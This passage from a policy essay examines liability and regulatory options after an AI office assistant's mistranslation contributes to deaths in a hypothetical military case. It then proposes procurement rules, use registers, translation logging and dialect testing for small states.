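Contracts limit what the ministry itself could recover from the supplier. Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months. If the ministry pays $30 a month for each of sixty users, the cap is $21,600. The cap applies to everything the ministry can claim, including any compensation it has paid to the miller's relatives. Suppliers would reply, with some justification, that no company could insure its buyers against the consequences of war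 while charging $30 a month for a word processor.

The relatives did not sign the contract, so its cap does not bind them. They could sue the companies for negligence, but would have to find a court with jurisdiction and show that the companies owed them a duty. They would also have to show that the companies helped cause the deaths, and the companies could cite in their defence the decisions of the commander who gave the order and the analyst who left out a warning.

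A cheaper but weaker option is to complain to one of the offices that some fifty governments run under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. These offices hear complaints about corporate conduct. They can mediate and publish findings, but they can't order a company to pay.

Complaints about Microsoft's work for Israel have relied partly on privacy law. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate whether Microsoft had unlawfully processed Palestinians' personal data for the Israeli military. The commission said it was assessing the complaint. EU data protection law can apply to a company established in Europe even when the people concerned live elsewhere. The law's national security exception is meant for EU member states, so a company probably could not rely on it when processing data for a foreign army.

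If the complaint succeeds, it could be the most practical way to hold a provider accountable, because the regulator can demand documents and impose fines. But it would address only the handling of personal data. A regulator could rule that a company should not have stored a phone call and still not examine whether the call was translated correctly.

### Do the new declarations and talks reach decision support?

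The third REAIM summit on military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that 35 of the 80 states represented endorsed its declaration. About sixty states had supported each of the two earlier summits. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, connect the drop to strained relations between the United States and its allies, and note that neither the United States nor China signed. More states endorsed it later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, Canada, Ireland and Ukraine, but not New Zealand or Israel.

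The declaration covers decision support. REAIM (2026) lists "more timely and better-informed decision-making" among the benefits of military AI when forces apply it properly. Under the declaration, governments should also assess risks in more detail and document decisions so that accountability remains traceable, though Ermert describes the documentation point as applying to automated weapon systems. The declaration isn't enforceable and, like the 2024 blueprint, might not cover an AI office assistant that nobody bought as a military tool.

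The talks on autonomous weapons could lead to stronger rules with a narrower scope. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start work on rules for these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states wanted binding rules.

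A group of government experts had spent three years preparing possible elements of such rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The invented assistant is clearly outside that description, because it only translated a sentence and soldiers did the rest.

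According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It could therefore cover some decision-support software. A system that can send a target directly to a gun and fire it would seem to be covered, even when the army keeps a person in charge of firing. The description would not cover software with no connection to a weapon, or what Blanchard and Bruun call de facto autonomous weapons, where an officer formally approves each target but no longer exercises any judgement.

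This is a pity, because the draft lists much of what the hypothetical ministry lacked. Under the draft, states should test systems in realistic conditions, train their users, take measures against automation bias and have a way to investigate incidents. A government could apply the same list to its translation software, but the draft would not require it to.

Decision support had no international forum of its own when Blanchard and Bruun compared the options in 2025. Adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons would use a decade of expertise, but those talks avoid singling out AI and are mainly about the use of force. A separate process could cover everything from logistics to intelligence, but agreeing on its scope would take years, and its rules might conflict with those made elsewhere.

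In June 2026 the UN held three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, including tools for targeting and decision-making. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States stayed away. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), GCSP suggests that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, but expects difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. Smaller states may be more willing, since many of those Afina heard from preferred the UN to outside initiatives such as REAIM.

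### Procurement, registers, logs and tests

In their SIPRI study, Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their legal duties and policy commitments on military AI into their procurement rules, publish what they expect from suppliers (including acceptable error rates and test methods), and discuss procurement in international meetings so that each country doesn't have to work everything out alone. The second recommendation would help small states most, because a ministry with two procurement officers could copy another country's published requirements. It could also use a contract to require the documents its lawyers need for a review.

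The weakness of Goussac and Boulanin's three recommendations is their scope, which excludes routine administrative purchases such as the invented ministry's office suite. The ministry could have followed all three perfectly and still bought the suite without anyone asking about intercepts.

A register of uses would close some of that gap. It would list each task, such as "translating intercepts, northern sector", with the tool, the officer responsible and the date of the last test. A list of products would be much less useful because it would have one line for the whole office suite. The register depends on staff reporting what they do, and an analyst who expects a reprimand will keep quiet. A ministry would probably learn more by promising not to punish anyone who reports a use during the first three months.

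Logging is the cheapest of these measures and the most useful after something goes wrong. For each translation that could affect an operation, the unit should keep the original message, the assistant's answer, the model version if the product shows it, and the name of anyone who checked the result. These records would have let an investigator find the mistaken verb, and would have protected the analyst by showing that she copied the answer faithfully. The file would show an enemy which messages the army could read, so the unit should keep it on its own network rather than in a chat history on the provider's servers.

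A minimum test before operational use might have stopped the patrol if it used local messages, though logging would not have. A few hundred old intercepts from the border would probably have included the dialect, and the verb would have shown up as a repeated error. A test on standard news text would have missed it and made the ministry more confident. The test should come with a rule about attacks, because even a good result leaves some errors.

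Separating civilian and military infrastructure addresses a different danger, that attacks on military targets will harm civilians. Article 58 of the protocol asks states, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Keeping an army's targeting data out of the building that holds hospital records fits that duty. But it doesn't make a translation more accurate, and a small ministry should pay for testing first.

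### Is this too slow and costly for a small state?

Small states can object that they have neither the people nor the time for a full procurement. It needs lawyers, engineers and testers whom a small ministry doesn't employ, and in a war the enemy won't wait for it to finish.

This is a good argument against putting every assistant through a weapons-style procurement, but a much weaker one against checking a particular use. Testing the assistant on 300 old messages, with two speakers of the dialect and a third person to compare the versions, would take 75 hours at five minutes per person per message, or about two weeks' work for one person. Following the rule about checking the original before an attack takes one telephone call each time.

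The main shortage may be of people who speak the dialect. A ministry that can't find two speakers for a test can't know how good the translations are, and spending more on software won't change that. It could ask an ally or a trusted outside laboratory to run the test. Countries that share a language could also share results if they use the same version of the model. If neither is possible, the ministry should treat each translation as a lead to follow up.

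In an emergency, a ministry could let a named officer approve an untested use for thirty days, with the approval ending then unless someone has run the test. This would have allowed Ukraine to use almost everything it accepted in the first month. Some officers would renew the approval repeatedly without testing, so a second renewal should need the minister's signature.

Going without the assistant can also lead to harm, because an intercept that nobody can read may contain a warning of an ambush. A poor translation is often better than none. The required check can depend on what the unit plans to do with the answer. If the analyst had used the same wrong translation only to send the patrol around the miller's house, the only result would have been a longer walk for the soldiers.
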